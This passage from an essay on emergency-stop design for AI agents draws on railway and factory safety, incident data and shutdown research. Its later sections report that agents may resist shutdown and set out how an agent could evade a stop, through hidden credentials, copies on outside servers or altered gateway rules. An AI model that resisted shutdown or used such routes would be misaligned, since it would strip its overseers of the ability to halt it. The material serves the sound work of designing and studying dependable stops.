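Trains share track, so a train that stops unexpectedly is a danger to the next one. *The Law of Stop* describes the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book in London, which required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box sooner, and clip detonators to the rail. These small explosive charges went off under the wheels of an approaching train. He placed one at a quarter of a mile, another at half a mile and three more at the end of his walk.

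A driver who heard the explosion had to stop and then proceed cautiously, and the absence of any further signal "must be considered equal to the exhibition of a Danger Signal". The driver therefore stayed cautious even if the guard was injured or out of sight. Engine drivers, guards and gatekeepers all carried detonators on duty, so many people could give the warning.

PROFIsafe applies this principle more strictly. The driver treated silence as a danger only after an explosion, whereas a PROFIsafe device stops whenever valid messages stop arriving. Most agents today carry on when they hear nothing, like a driver who has not yet reached the first detonator. The lapsing permission in the scheme above would make them stop instead, as a PROFIsafe device does, so the railway example supports the industrial model on this point.

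The train passenger alarm is a stronger argument against the stop button. On current British trains, an alarm pulled at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop or continue to the next platform, where passengers can leave safely. This breaks ISO's single-action rule for a good reason, since the driver knows where the train is and a passenger who sees smoke in the carriage may not.

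The arrangement can leave passengers unsure whether anyone has responded to the alarm. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled train pulled the alarm, saw little or no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers. The agent scheme addresses this problem with acknowledgements, so the person who presses the button can see which companies have acted. But the scheme has no equivalent of the driver's discretion. Its designer chooses between agent categories 0 and 1 in advance, without knowing how much of its work an agent will have done when the stop arrives.

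### Why agents are harder than trains

Stopping an agent may require the right order, as in a plant, and coordination between several parties, as on a railway. Perez lists six places where someone could intervene:

- the AI model that produces the instructions
- the connections between the agent's program and its tools
- the server that runs the program
- the servers that run the model
- the processors inside those servers
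- the power supply

Each intervention has limits. If the developer stops the model's output, other software may still carry out instructions the model has already issued. If the deployer, the company that uses the agent, blocks one tool, the agent may try another. An agent that loses its server can restart elsewhere, and a power cut may corrupt the logs that staff need to investigate. None of these steps recalls a payment or message that has already been sent. Different companies usually control the six places, and no single company can stop everything. Perez adds that an agent may act to avoid being stopped, whereas a train keeps moving only because of its momentum.

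Most of this counts against a button that acts in one place. The scheme sends its stop to every enforcement point in the span of control, so a program that loses one tool should lose the others too. But a common message format doesn't give anyone authority over another company. Perez recalls the Conficker worm, which began spreading between computers in November 2008. Antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but one participant later said that the group could not compel its members, because they would have left. A stop message has the same weakness if companies take part voluntarily, so the scheme needs contracts or laws that require them to obey it.

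Perez would keep the stop button but objects to relying on it alone. In one of his scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. He would require the makers of such equipment to fit a clearly marked manual control that anyone could use without a password.

### A study of 1,213 incidents

To find out how often anyone stops harmful AI, Perez analysed 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI. Two language models from rival companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded every case without seeing each other's answers. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez excluded 187 cases in which AI played only an incidental part. The other 1,213 divide as follows:

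| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| A stop was possible, but nobody had the authority to require it | 506 |
| A stop was possible, but the technology for it was missing | 126 |

In 972 incidents, or about 80%, there was no stop. Institutions were responsible for most of the 241 stops that did occur. Companies withdrew products, regulators and courts issued orders, and platforms cut off access. Only 32 of the stops came from a technical cut-off inside the system.

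American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, and defendants challenged it in court. Anyone running the program could have switched it off, but no institution was responsible for reviewing and suspending it.

The pattern reverses for agentic systems, which Perez defines as systems that pursue a goal over several steps with limited supervision. Among incidents involving these systems, authority was missing in 5 and technology was missing in 30. Only 6 of those 30 involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and 1 involved another kind of system.

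The 80% figure depends partly on a strict definition of a stop. In 2016, a security robot in a California shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm had already happened. In many such cases nobody would have had time to press a button. The database also collects things that went wrong, so a stop that prevented harm is less likely to appear in it.

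The coding has weaknesses too. The two models agreed on only 60% of incidents when judging whether a stop was possible. Perez, the study's only author, personally decided the disputed cases involving agentic systems or physical harm and settled the rest with rules he had set in advance. He also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, most of them difficult, and changed 5. But the models coded 677 incidents identically without his intervention, and about 83% of those had no stop, so the main result doesn't depend on his decisions.

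The division between authority and technology is less reliable. Perez instructed the models to count deepfakes and similar content on platforms as a failure of authority, and Claude cited that instruction in 331 of the 506 cases. The figures for agentic systems depend on his least reliable classifications, and he had not planned that comparison.

For a program like COMPAS, the study supports Perez's view, because people disagreed about whether it was doing harm at all and a stop button can't resolve that disagreement. For vehicles and robots, the technology itself was often missing, which is a reason to build better stops. Six incidents are too few to show which problem is more common with software agents.

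### Graded responses

Another objection is that milder measures are better in most cases, although people must still be able to interrupt agents. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include interruptibility among ten principles in their report on agents, a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities. They also describe forms of oversight that go beyond approving or rejecting an action.

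OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to supervise it on sensitive sites such as email, and declines high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can let a person edit a proposed action before it goes ahead. People can also review an agent's plan before it starts, have the agent flag irreversible steps, or redirect it in the middle of a task.

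The school's order shows the appeal of this approach. A staff member reviewing the plan could have changed 300 laptops to 30 before the agent contacted the supplier. Nobody would have needed to stop the agent, and the school would still have received its laptops.

But these measures depend on people paying attention. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic and Perplexity warn of approval fatigue, in which users see so many requests that they approve them without reading. Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupt agents more often, even though they more often let them act without approval. People who check fewer steps and intervene when something looks wrong need a dependable way to interrupt, though Anthropic's finding concerns everyday use, not emergencies.

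Factories already combine graded responses with an emergency stop, which they keep in reserve for when other safeguards fail. PackML lets an operator hold a packaging machine without aborting its work, and a light curtain can pause a robot while someone loads a part. Some escalators also have two kinds of stop. According to Perez, a "glide stop" brings the steps gently to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres) when there is no emergency, while the emergency stop acts at once.

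In an emergency, however, a person may have no time to choose between responses, so ISO leaves that choice to the designer. Graded controls are better for correcting an agent that has misunderstood its task, but the button is better when nobody knows what the agent will do next. If a company offers only the button, its staff have a reason to hesitate before correcting small errors, because each correction would interrupt the whole task.

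### One switch for everything

Some security specialists doubt that a universal switch could work. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security calls it "near impossible to implement today" and compares it to shutting down the internet worldwide. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of Check Point says that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres, and that people would have to find all of it before shutting it off. Gary Barlet of Illumio adds that suddenly losing a model could disrupt every organisation that relies on it. All three work for companies that sell security products, but their objections don't depend on those products.

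Each emergency stop button in a factory stops only the machines in its span of control. There is no universal switch there either. The standards set common rules across plants, so a technician who changes plants knows what a red button does. The agent scheme would likewise use widely shared rules but limit which agents each stop affects.

The critics' own advice is close to this. IT Brew reports that Rebholz tells companies to control their own agents and block hostile ones from outside. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert recommends dividing agents into small local groups, which are effectively spans of control, and giving each workload an identity so that staff can revoke its access. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular suggests credentials that expire after a set time, which would work like the scheme's lapsing permission.

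Wilson's objection still applies within a single company, because nobody can assign an agent to a span without knowing that the agent exists. The designer of a production cell can walk round it and count the machines, but an employee may start an agent on a laptop without telling anyone. Local stops are also uncommon. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, cited by ITPro, 79% said they had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time.

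Barlet's concern about disruption is a reason to give stops a narrow span of control. A wide span disrupts more customers, as when Anthropic's withdrawal in June cut off American customers too.

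## Whether halted work is left in a safe state

Clause 4.1.1.6 of ISO 13850 requires that a technician be able to press an emergency stop without weighing the consequences. This is possible only because designers have already made the stopped condition safe. Supporters and critics of the industrial model disagree about whether anyone can make stopping safe for a software agent, which may be halfway through almost any task when it is stopped. The EU's AI Act calls for a stop button or similar procedure that brings a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state". According to *The Law of Stop*, such provisions rarely specify what counts as a safe state.

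An agent that always obeyed a stop command could still leave its work in an unsafe state. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the command priority over all of an agent's other goals, on the condition that "the surrounding infrastructure can handle the resulting transition to a safe state" (quoted in Perez). Their proposal therefore depends on infrastructure that someone still has to build.

### Machines that are dangerous when stopped

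A stopped machine can still be dangerous. DGUV's *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, covers vertical axes, the machine parts that raise and lower a load. When such an axis stands still, usually only the brake inside its motor holds it up, and wear or oil can weaken that brake until the axis drops.

The insurers' remedy depends on how far people go under the load. If locked guards keep everyone out from under it, the brake needs no extra device. If workers briefly reach under it with their arms, the machine must test the brake automatically at least once every eight hours or every shift. If their work requires them to stand under it, the axis needs a second, independent means of holding the load.

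A brake that passes the test can hold a stationary load, but in an emergency it may be too weak to stop a moving one as quickly as expected. DGUV therefore prefers a category 1 stop, in which the motor slows the axis and the brake only has to hold it.

Other equipment, such as a magnetic chuck, has to stay powered through the stop. *Safe system stop in the event of power failure*, from a manual by the drive manufacturer Beckhoff, describes separate supplies for a drive's control electronics and its brake. A battery-backed supply keeps the electronics running until every axis has stopped. Without that supply, a lifting axis could run unbraked into the end of its travel.

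### The train at Lac-Mégantic

In July 2013, a train that had been standing still for two hours rolled into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*, an engineer working alone had parked the train's 72 tank cars of crude oil at about 22:50 on a slope 7.2 miles (about 12 kilometres) from the town. The locomotives' air brakes held the train, and a running engine maintained their pressure.

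Hand brakes need no air, so they were supposed to hold the train by themselves. The engineer set them on seven vehicles, although the railway's table called for at least nine on a train of that length. He then tested them without releasing the locomotives' air brakes, so the test couldn't show whether the hand brakes were enough.

After he left, the one locomotive still running caught fire. Firefighters shut it down with the emergency fuel cut-off, following the railway's instructions. With the engine off, air slowly leaked from the brakes. An hour later, the pressure in the locomotives' brakes had fallen from 69 to 27 pounds per square inch, and the train began to move. It reached 65 miles per hour (about 105 km/h) before 63 of the tank cars derailed in the town.

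To protect against lost air, trains apply the brakes on every car after a large enough drop in pressure along the train. But when the Transportation Safety Board of Canada repeated the leak on a similar train, the pressure fell too slowly to trigger the brakes. The network messages in Walter's example failed to trigger a simple timer in the same way.

The firefighters acted as a person at a stop button is expected to under clause 4.1.1.6. They saw a danger and used the shut-off without working out what else the engine was doing. But the precautions that should have made the shutdown safe had failed. The shutdown was not the only cause of the derailment. Investigators listed 18 contributing factors, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report Lists Many Contributing Factors in Lac-Megantic Derailment* (2014).

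Some of the locomotives came to rest on a rising slope beyond the town. About an hour and a half later, during the evacuation, they rolled back towards the town and hit the other locomotives.

The railway had already told crews not to rely on air brakes to hold a parked train. On 23 July, Canada's transport department went further and prohibited railways from leaving a locomotive unattended on a main track with loaded tank cars of dangerous goods attached. Someone now had to stay with these trains on main tracks, so safety there did not depend only on better brakes.

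### What a stop leaves behind

For an agent, the condition left by a stop depends on what it has already done and whether anyone can undo it. Its actions fall into three classes:

| Class | Example | What staff can do after the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Editing a document whose earlier versions are saved | Restore the earlier version |
| Reversible at a cost | Moving 40 nurses to different shifts | Restore the old rota, though some nurses have changed their plans |
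| Final | Emailing a confidential file to an outsider | Prevent further emails |

A recoverable action can become unrecoverable after the agent stops. A deleted file, for example, can be restored only until the last backup expires. An opinion column in Gulf News describes an agent that is stopped after sending a payment instruction to another system. Staff then have to find out whether the payment is pending, has completed or can still be halted. An operator who declares a safe state should also say how long it will last, because the agent's surroundings keep changing after the stop, as the air pressure did on the parked train.

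A series of actions can be harder to stop safely than a single irreversible one if stopping partway is worse than either finishing or never starting. For example, an agent that removes a patient from one waiting list before adding them to another could be halted while the patient is on neither. A sent email may do harm, but it leaves nothing half done. One way to repair a half-finished series is a compensating transaction, which cancels the effect of an earlier action, as a credit offsets a charge.

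*The Law of Stop* cites a 2025 survey by Su and colleagues, which found that many deployed agents have no rollback, the ability to return a system to its earlier condition. In another case that Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match an agent owner's and gave the agent orders. The agent deleted its own files, gave him its administrative privileges and shut itself down, so it stopped without being left in a safe state.

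That case and the Meta researcher's deleted inbox show that such damage happens, but not how often. Buyers can't easily get this information from suppliers. A review of 30 deployed agents, also cited by Perez, found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them, and almost no disclosure by developers about stop features.

### A database migration stopped halfway

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to move 100,000 patient records to a new database while the wards keep working. The agent moves 1,000 records at a time. For each batch, it spends 20 seconds copying the records, then 5 seconds deleting the originals, then 5 seconds updating the directory that the hospital's other programs use to find each record. Someone presses the stop during the 61st batch.

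Under agent category 0, the result depends on when the agent loses its access. If it loses access while copying, the originals are intact and the directory still points to them, so the unfinished copy only takes up space. But if it loses access in the last 10 seconds, some or all of the originals are gone and the directory still points to at least some of the missing ones. A doctor who opens one of those records finds nothing. A stop at a random moment has a one in three chance of causing this, and it can affect up to 1,000 patients.

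Agent category 1 avoids the gap. A fixed program takes over for at most 20 seconds. If the copying is unfinished, the program removes the partial copy, which takes perhaps 5 seconds. If the deletion has begun, the program completes the batch in at most 10 seconds. Either way, every patient has a record that doctors can open.

However, the person may have pressed the stop because the agent was copying records without the patients' allergies. Completing the batch would then delete the remaining good originals, which an agent category 0 stop would have saved. An orderly finish is safe only if the work was correct up to that point, and the person pressing the stop may have good reason to think it wasn't. Neither category restores the allergy data missing from the 60,000 records already moved.

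The hospital can avoid this choice by changing the order of the work. The agent copies a batch and updates the directory, but keeps the originals until a person has checked the whole migration. Database software can group the 1,000 directory changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. An agent category 0 stop at any moment then leaves every patient with a readable record, and the originals are still there if the copies are faulty. In exchange, the hospital needs extra storage and has to retire the old database later.

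A hazard remains if the pharmacy's older software reads only the old database and the agent also forwards new entries there. After the stop, a nurse might record an allergy that the pharmacy never sees. Stopping the agent is therefore safe at first but becomes more dangerous with each new entry. The hospital should give the forwarding to a small separate program that keeps running through the stop, just as designers keep a magnetic chuck energised during an emergency stop. That program should do nothing else, because the agent's stop won't halt it.

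### When cutting access prevents repair

If the hospital had kept the original order of work, staff would need to repair the directory after a badly timed stop. The agent's account might be the only one with permission to change both databases. Revoking it would end the danger from the agent but also prevent the repair. The agent's list of the records it moved may also be on a computer that the stop has isolated.

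Stopping a machine immediately can also leave it in an unsafe state. When a test reveals a weak brake on a vertical axis, DGUV requires the machine to move the axis to a safe position at once, if it still can. Raising the load takes motor power, so cutting the power first could leave the load hanging from the faulty brake.

The agent scheme therefore needs a repair account that still works after the stop, and a record of the agent's actions stored where the agent cannot access it. The closing calls of agent category 1 are not enough, because the program that makes them also loses access when the time limit expires. The repair account needs wide permissions, which makes it dangerous if the agent obtains its password, so the operator should keep the account locked until a named person needs it.

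### Services that cannot simply be off

Some agents do work that people depend on from minute to minute. If an agent sorts emergency calls for an ambulance service, stopping it leaves callers waiting, which is harmful even if the agent has left no task half done.

California's legislature recognised this problem in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which the governor vetoed on 29 September 2024. The bill would have covered very large AI models, such as those costing more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly shut down the training and every copy of the model under its control. When shutting them down, the developer would have had to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

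This requires whoever orders the shutdown to consider its effects, which is close to the opposite of clause 4.1.1.6. The bill also required a written protocol describing when the developer would shut a model down, so the developer could have done some of that thinking in advance. But a developer may not know which hospitals or power companies depend on its model, so it may not be able to plan for the effects on them.

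For a burner fan, designers solve the problem by choosing a safe state other than "off". The ambulance service could likewise define its safe state as a handover to human dispatchers. Stopping the agent would then be harmless only while enough dispatchers were on duty and well practised, and keeping them so would reduce the savings from using an agent. If the service couldn't maintain any substitute, stopping the agent might increase the risk to callers. ISO leaves some machines out of its standard for this reason, and the agent, like those machines, would need other safeguards.

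### Allowing only work that can stop safely

Defenders of the industrial model can reply that an agent should act only where someone has declared a safe state in advance. The gateway would hold a list of permitted tasks, each with its agent category, its safe state and how long that state lasts, and would refuse everything else. This follows the Canadian order on tank cars, which prohibited an arrangement that nobody could trust to stay safe unattended.

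The rule would still allow much office work. An agent could draft letters, edit documents with saved versions and move records while keeping the originals. It could also send emails, since each one is complete once sent, but the operator would need to separately limit how many it sends or have a person approve them.

The rule would exclude deleting the only copy of something and running a service that has no substitute. It would also exclude most open-ended work on live systems, because nobody can list every command that an agent with full access to a server might write, the way a designer can list the movements of a press. Many of these agents could work on a copy instead. A programming agent, for instance, can change a company's software in a copy that staff can discard at any moment. Only transferring the finished changes to the live system would need a declared safe state.

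Copies don't help when the work has to happen on the live system, such as repairing a network during an outage. The rule would exclude agents from this work, even though a company may want them most there. For patient records and payments, using copies mostly adds storage and some delay, which is reasonable in exchange for a stop that anyone can press without hesitation. For urgent repairs, a company might let a qualified person decide when to stop the agent, and accept that the agent's stop no longer meets clause 4.1.1.6.

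Safe steps can also add up to an unsafe result. *The Law of Stop* describes research in which agents gradually crossed a limit through small steps that each seemed sensible. The declaration therefore has to cover whole tasks as well as single actions.

A declaration can also be wrong, just as the engineer overestimated the parked train's hand brakes. The operator can check it by running the task on a copy, cutting the agent's access at random moments and inspecting what is left. Stopping an idle agent would prove little, just as a brake that holds a stationary load may not stop a moving one.

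In the hospital's original design, each trial would have a one in three chance of exposing the missing records, so ten trials would miss the fault less than 2% of the time. But if the dangerous moment lasted only half a second in each 30-second batch, ten trials would miss it about 85% of the time, and the hospital would need about 180 trials for a 95% chance of finding it.

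## Whether an agent can ignore or defeat the stop

Stopping the hospital's migration at 180 random moments would probably expose a dangerous half-second, because the fault is there whether or not anyone tests for it. The machinery standards treat most failures this way. A contact welds shut or a cable breaks no matter whom that helps or harms. An agent that pursues a goal may be different, because a stop can prevent it from reaching that goal. Critics of the industrial model doubt that protection against accidents will hold against an agent that works to defeat the stop. Supporters reply that an agent's goal doesn't matter if the agent has no way to act on it.

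### Accidents and attacks

PROFIsafe is very good at catching accidental errors. The PROFIBUS association calculates that the protocol's failure rate meets the association's target even on a connection where one bit in a hundred arrives wrong.

This calculation assumes that errors are not deliberate, so the tiny chance of an accidental match offers no protection against forgery. The CRC polynomial is public, because manufacturers need it to build compatible devices, and computing a check value requires no secret. Someone with access to the network and the connection's settings could therefore write a false message and compute the correct check value for it.

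The safety address shows only that a message belongs to the right connection, and only if every sender is honest. PROFIBUS says the address lets a receiver verify a message's authenticity, but in computer security "authenticity" usually means proof of who sent the message. That proof requires a secret, such as the private key that signs the agent scheme's stop messages.

Deliberate attacks also make the industrial practice of duplicating parts less effective. If each of two gateways fails to block one in 100 forbidden calls, and the failures are unrelated, both fail on only one in 10,000. But if the same password controls both gateways, whoever steals it can disable both. The maximum stop times in the agent scheme allow for only one failure at a time, and an attacker may cause several at once.

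### Triton

The best-known attack on an industrial safety system came 18 years after PROFIsafe was introduced and involved a different maker's equipment. According to the FBI, attackers used malware called Triton in June and August 2017 against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, which start an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The US government has attributed Triton to a Russian state research institute that supports the country's armed forces.

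The Triton attackers gained remote access to a safety system workstation and tried to reprogram the controllers so that the safety functions would not work properly. CCDCOE's *Triton (2017)*, a case summary from a NATO-linked cyber defence centre, says the apparent aim was physical damage. McAfee's *Triton Malware Spearheads Latest Attacks on Industrial Systems* treats the goal as less certain, because an accidental plant shutdown led investigators to the malware.

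CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, uses the name HatMan for the malware. Its analysis, *HatMan*, calls the ability to take over a safety system "nearly unprecedented". Earlier malware had attacked industrial equipment, but not the system meant to make the plant safe when everything else failed. Operators may take more risks when they trust a safety controller, so a secretly altered one can be worse than none. The controller's safety integrity level does not cover the altered program, since the rating applies to the program the designers wrote.

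The malware needed unrestricted access to the safety network, according to CISA's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to isolate that network and scan every disc and USB drive before using it there. It also told them to set an alarm for whenever the controller's key switch, which malware can't turn, was in program mode, and to remove the key and lock it away.

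Industrial standards now treat safety and security as separate but connected tasks. IEC 61508 covers failures of safety equipment, while the IEC 62443 series covers attacks on industrial control systems. Under IEC 62443, designers group equipment with similar security needs into network zones, control the connections between zones, and give each zone a target security level from 1 to 4. These levels resemble safety integrity levels, but they describe the attacker's skill and resources, from casual misuse at level 1 to well-funded specialists at level 4. Since its 2010 edition, IEC 61508 has also called for designers to consider malicious actions when they analyse hazards, and it refers them to IEC 62443 for the security work.

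A certified stop for agents would need one assessment of how often the gateway fails by itself and another of how hard it is to break into. The second would also have to cover a threat that the plant did not face, which is that the agent itself may try to get around the stop.

### Why an agent might avoid its own stop

Unlike an industrial press, a software agent with a goal might benefit if its emergency stop fails, because it is more likely to reach the goal if it keeps running. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarises the problem as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A goal and the ability to plan are enough to create this problem, even if the agent has no survival instinct.

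*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when such an agent would leave its off switch alone. In the game, a robot wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

Let U be the action's value to the person, and let E be the probability-weighted average over everything the robot considers possible. Acting at once is worth E[U], and switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring to her is worth E[max(U, 0)].

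Suppose an agent believes a purchase has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10:

Acting = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Deferring = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The agent does better by deferring, because the owner will prevent the bad purchase. But owners make mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability p, whether the purchase is good or bad, then

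Deferring = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 10 × p = 6 − 10p

At an error rate of 40%, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting. Above that rate, the agent does better by ignoring her.

The limit becomes stricter as the agent grows more confident. The table repeats the calculation for other beliefs about the same purchase.

| Chance that the purchase is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to someone who never errs | Highest error rate at which deferring is no worse than acting |
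|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

When the stakes are equal on both sides, an agent gains by deferring to its owner only while the owner is wrong less often than the agent expects to be wrong itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove for the general case that an agent certain of its judgement defers only to someone who never errs. This is a problem for a stop button, because people need one most when an agent is confident and mistaken.

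The agent gains from waiting only because the owner's decision contains information. If the switch shut the agent down at random half the time, waiting would be worth 1 and acting would still be worth 2.

The emergency stop in ISO 13850 fits this theory badly because people are meant to press the button without considering the effects, so a press may be weak evidence of whether the agent's action was good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. An agent that reasoned this way might also discount a press from a frightened clerk. A stop that anyone can use in a hurry therefore can't depend on the agent's judgement of the person who pressed it.

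Designers can't solve the problem by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because it would be useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss of value grows with the number of actions the agent can choose from. They also assume that the agent learns about its objective only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch first, consult that source and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and shows that the agent's choice depends on five statistics.

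### Learning from interruptions

An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, examines this in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. In its example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns about 0.5 on average, less than sorting, which gives the robot an unintended incentive to stay indoors.

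Orseau and Armstrong propose temporarily overriding the robot's behaviour while keeping the override from affecting what the robot learns. They call a learner safely interruptible if, even after many interruptions, it comes to behave as though it won't be interrupted again.

Q-learning, a standard method, already has this property. It values each action as though the best available action will come next, so its estimates don't change if a person forces a different one. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the action that actually came next. Interruptions therefore lower its estimates, and it learns to avoid situations where they occur. A small change fixes this by making Sarsa learn from an action it would have chosen itself.

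The proofs require that a press of the stop button sometimes have no effect early in training, because a robot that people interrupt too often may never explore enough to learn its task. The chance that a press works rises towards 100% as training continues. This could be reasonable in a laboratory, where another switch can cut the power, but it would be unacceptable for an emergency stop in a factory.

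The results may not apply to the language models behind many software agents. Developers often train these models with policy gradients, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every method of this general kind can be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, lists both policy gradients and Sarsa as not safely interruptible, though sometimes fixable.

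Orseau and Armstrong also leave scheduled interruptions for later work. An agent that knows it will lose power at 2 a.m. should prepare its current task for the interruption without resisting it, and they think this may need a completely different solution. An agent stopped under agent category 1 also gets notice, though only seconds in advance, and this is another reason to let a fixed program make the closing calls.

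### The shutdown theorems

The off-switch game assumes that the agent wants what is best for a person. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley considers agents with a much wider range of goals. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems that show why these requirements conflict.

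His first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers to keep running, and try to cause one if it prefers to shut down. This holds under six conditions, including that the agent has consistent preferences, looks at least one step ahead and doesn't mind the act of manipulating the button.

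An agent with no preference either way would leave the button alone, but the second theorem suggests that a useful agent will rarely be so neutral. Thornley imagines an agent that can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. When two runs are equally long, it prefers the one with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent can always rank two outcomes or treat them as equally good, it can be neutral about at most 6 of those pairs. For example, if 3 facts in a short run are as good as 3 in a long one, then 4 in a long run must be better than 3 in a short one. The agent therefore prefers one run to the other in at least 30 pairs, and whether the button is pressed may determine which run it gets.

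Manipulating the button takes time and effort, which might deter an agent. The third theorem shows that a patient agent will sometimes accept a worse result now to control the button later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up for that control. Patience is useful in an agent managing a long project, so Thornley finds a trade-off between usefulness and safe shutdown.

The theorems don't prove that every agent will resist, because an agent that breaks any one of their conditions may escape them. Thornley presents the conditions partly as a guide for designers. Designers could train an agent to dislike touching the button, but he doubts that anyone could confirm that the dislike was strong and general enough. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets a similar target for designers, that once someone has ordered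 a shutdown, blocking it must always be the worse choice for the agent.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. He argues that a request to stop can change what an agent prefers, just as his dog would rather eat something foul than leave it, but drops it when told to. The request is a warning that the agent's action may have bad results, and an agent that respects people's wishes has a further reason to comply. This is a good reply to anyone who expects all capable agents to resist, but it is less help to someone designing an emergency stop, because someone may have pressed the button because the agent misunderstood those wishes.

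Thorstad also warns that attempts to remove resistance can make agents less useful. One method trains an agent to have no preference between long and short runs. In his example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses it to collect more coins, but the neutral agent only sometimes presses it, however many coins it gives up. A company might accept this loss if it sets the agent's working hours itself, but the loss would matter more if the agent had to decide when a job was finished.

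Experiments and incidents in 2026, including the Hugging Face break-in, have shown some models acting against shutdown or containment. Thorstad considers the experiments too limited to show that models would resist when a catastrophe was at stake. *The Law of Stop*, which draws on a review of roughly 130 sources, concludes that engineers have made real progress against resistance but have no robust solution. For now, a stop should not rely on the agent's cooperation.

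### The model proposes, the program acts

The theory assumes that the agent can interfere with its stop. In the off-switch game, the robot moves first and can bypass the person. Thornley limits his argument to powerful agents, which can interfere with people's ability to shut them down. He contrasts them with DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero, which doesn't know that people can shut it down and couldn't prevent it, so whether it stops depends "only on what we want".

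Supporters of an outside stop want every agent to be controllable in the way MuZero is. An agent's model only proposes actions, and a conventional program carries them out, so a gateway can refuse the program's requests regardless of what the model outputs.

If the purchasing agent in the worked example cannot bypass its owner, it can only wait or switch itself off. Even if the owner is wrong half the time, waiting is worth 1 and switching off is worth 0. Above an error rate of 60%, the agent would do better to switch itself off, which is inconvenient but leaves the owner in control. *Human Control* (2023) similarly models the agent's decision to obey and the shutdown itself as separate events. An enforcement point can shut the agent down without the agent deciding to obey.

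This argument is sound when the agent's every route to the outside world passes through an enforcement point that the agent can't change. An agent that blocks the stop message gains little, because its permission still expires. It also can't persuade the gateway to let it continue, because the gateway applies fixed rules and doesn't interpret the agent's reasons.

The argument fails when the agent has access that the operator doesn't know about. Suppose an employee at the school gave the purchasing agent a personal login to an online shop for a test and never told anyone. After a stop, the school's gateway refuses all calls with the school's credentials, but the shop would still accept the personal login. If the agent runs on the school's own computer, the network control can block every connection that doesn't pass through the gateway, including those to the shop. If it runs elsewhere, the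 school has to rely on the shop to require a current permission, and a shop outside the scheme has no reason to do so.

Thornley mentions that software agents could resist shutdown by copying themselves to new servers. A copy still needs a model. If that model is available only through its developer's service, the developer can refuse the copy's requests, which makes the service another enforcement point. This doesn't work if anyone can download and run the model. *Human Control* counts a system as shut down only when any subagents have stopped too, and an operator who has blocked one known program can't be sure that all its subagents have stopped.

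| Situation | Does the stop still work? |
|---|---|
| The agent blocks the stop message | Yes, once its permission lapses |
| The agent has a forgotten password | Only if the network control blocks its use or the service requires a current permission |
| A copy runs outside the operator's network | Only if the services it needs refuse it |
| The agent can change the gateway's rules | No |

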